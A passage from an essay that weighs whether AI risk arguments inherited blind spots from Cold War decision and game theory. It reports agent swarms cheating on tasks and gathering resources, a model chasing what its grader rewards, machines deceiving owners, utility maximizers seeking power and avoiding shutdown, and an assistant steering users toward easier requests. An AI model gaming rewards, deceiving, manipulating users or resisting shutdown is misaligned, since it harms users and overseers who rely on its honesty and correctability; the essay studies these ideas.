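Groups of machines can be dangerous too. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes the OpenAI agents of that summer as swarms that coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, chose leaders, and sometimes sacrificed themselves. Self-sacrifice is consistent with Omohundro's argument for a drive toward self-preservation, because in that argument survival is only a means to a goal, and an agent that expects others to pursue the goal can do without it. His reasoning therefore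 extends to groups, although the results of safety tests of single agents may not carry over to them.

### Acting without understanding

Amadae's complaint that game theory removed understanding from rational action fairly describes the Cold War ideal, but it is a poor description of the AI that risk writers fear. A machine that can deceive its owners has to predict what they will notice and believe, so it needs at least a practical understanding of people. The risk writers doubt only that this understanding would make the machine care about people.

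Some of their older examples do depend on a failure to understand. In Hibbard's story, the chief executive worries about what the machine will count as harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that language models may have learned roughly what people mean by many evaluative words just by imitating human text. If so, a machine is less likely to cause a disaster by taking an order too literally. But the late version of o3 had learned what OpenAI's leadership supposedly preferred, and it still mostly did what it believed the grader would reward. Correcting this omission therefore removes one way for things to go wrong but doesn't refute the main argument.

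### Do the omissions matter?

Defenders of the risk writers can point out that an idea's origin doesn't show it to be false. Bellman developed his method partly on a disguised bombing problem, and it works just as well for repairing machines. If history shows that nobody tested an assumption outside its original setting, that is a reason to test it now rather than reject it.

They can also reply that a model can describe a danger without being an ideal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves use the utility-maximizer model this way. They cite results showing that utility maximizers with a wide range of goals would seek power and avoid being shut down, and they treat this as a reason to build something else.

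The critics reasonably answer that a warning about the wrong kind of agent can lead researchers to look for the wrong failures. Someone who expects a utility maximizer will look for the correct utility function or for ways to make maximization less dangerous. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would put more effort into systems that work like tools, with goals limited to the task at hand. Limiting goals this way is hard. Suppose an assistant earns 10 for completing an easy request and 4 for a hard one, and adds up its rewards across all requests. It gains 6 by persuading its user to ask for something easier, even though each reward looks harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on Thornley's work on incomplete preferences to suggest an assistant that ranks outcomes within each sequence of requests but has no preference between different sequences. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build one at scale.

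Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory would not cover such an assistant, and researchers who assumed that every advanced AI must obey the axioms would have had no reason to look for it. This inherited blind spot is probably shrinking, since recent work on reward-seeking starts from how companies train their models rather than from the axioms.

The charge of inheritance holds to very different degrees, from strongest to weakest:

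1. **The goal is taken as given.** Both literatures separate goals from the skill of achieving them, and AI textbooks credit utility theory by name. The risk writers made the separation a warning, but many alignment methods still assume settled preferences.
2. **Every state and its odds can be listed.** Formal models such as Hibbard's took this over with the mathematics. Most arguments in words never relied on it.
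3. **A single agent acts without institutions.** The early risk texts share this picture with Savage, but much of Cold War theory was about groups, and a lone agent is also simply easier to describe.
4. **Other parties are adversaries.** Some writing on races and deterrence borrows from Cold War strategy directly. The argument about a machine with the wrong goal does not need an enemy.
5. **Understanding is unnecessary.** The risk writers mostly assume the opposite, that the machine will understand people very well.
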